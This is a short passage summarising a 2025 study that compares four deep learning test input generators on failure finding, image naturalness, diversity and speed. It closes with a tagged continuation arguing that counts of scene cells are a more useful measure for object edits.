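*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares four programs, two of which use neuron coverage, on how well they find failures, how natural and diverse their images are, and how fast they run. The study found trade-offs between these qualities, and programs that did well on simple images could do poorly on complex ones. SinVAD, which combines neuron coverage with an autoencoder, could not handle the study's 300 by 300 pixel photographs, even after Mzoughi and colleagues tried to adapt it.

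For object edits, a count of scene cells is a more useful measure. It misses anything the tester's list omits, but each empty cell is a specific scene to try next.
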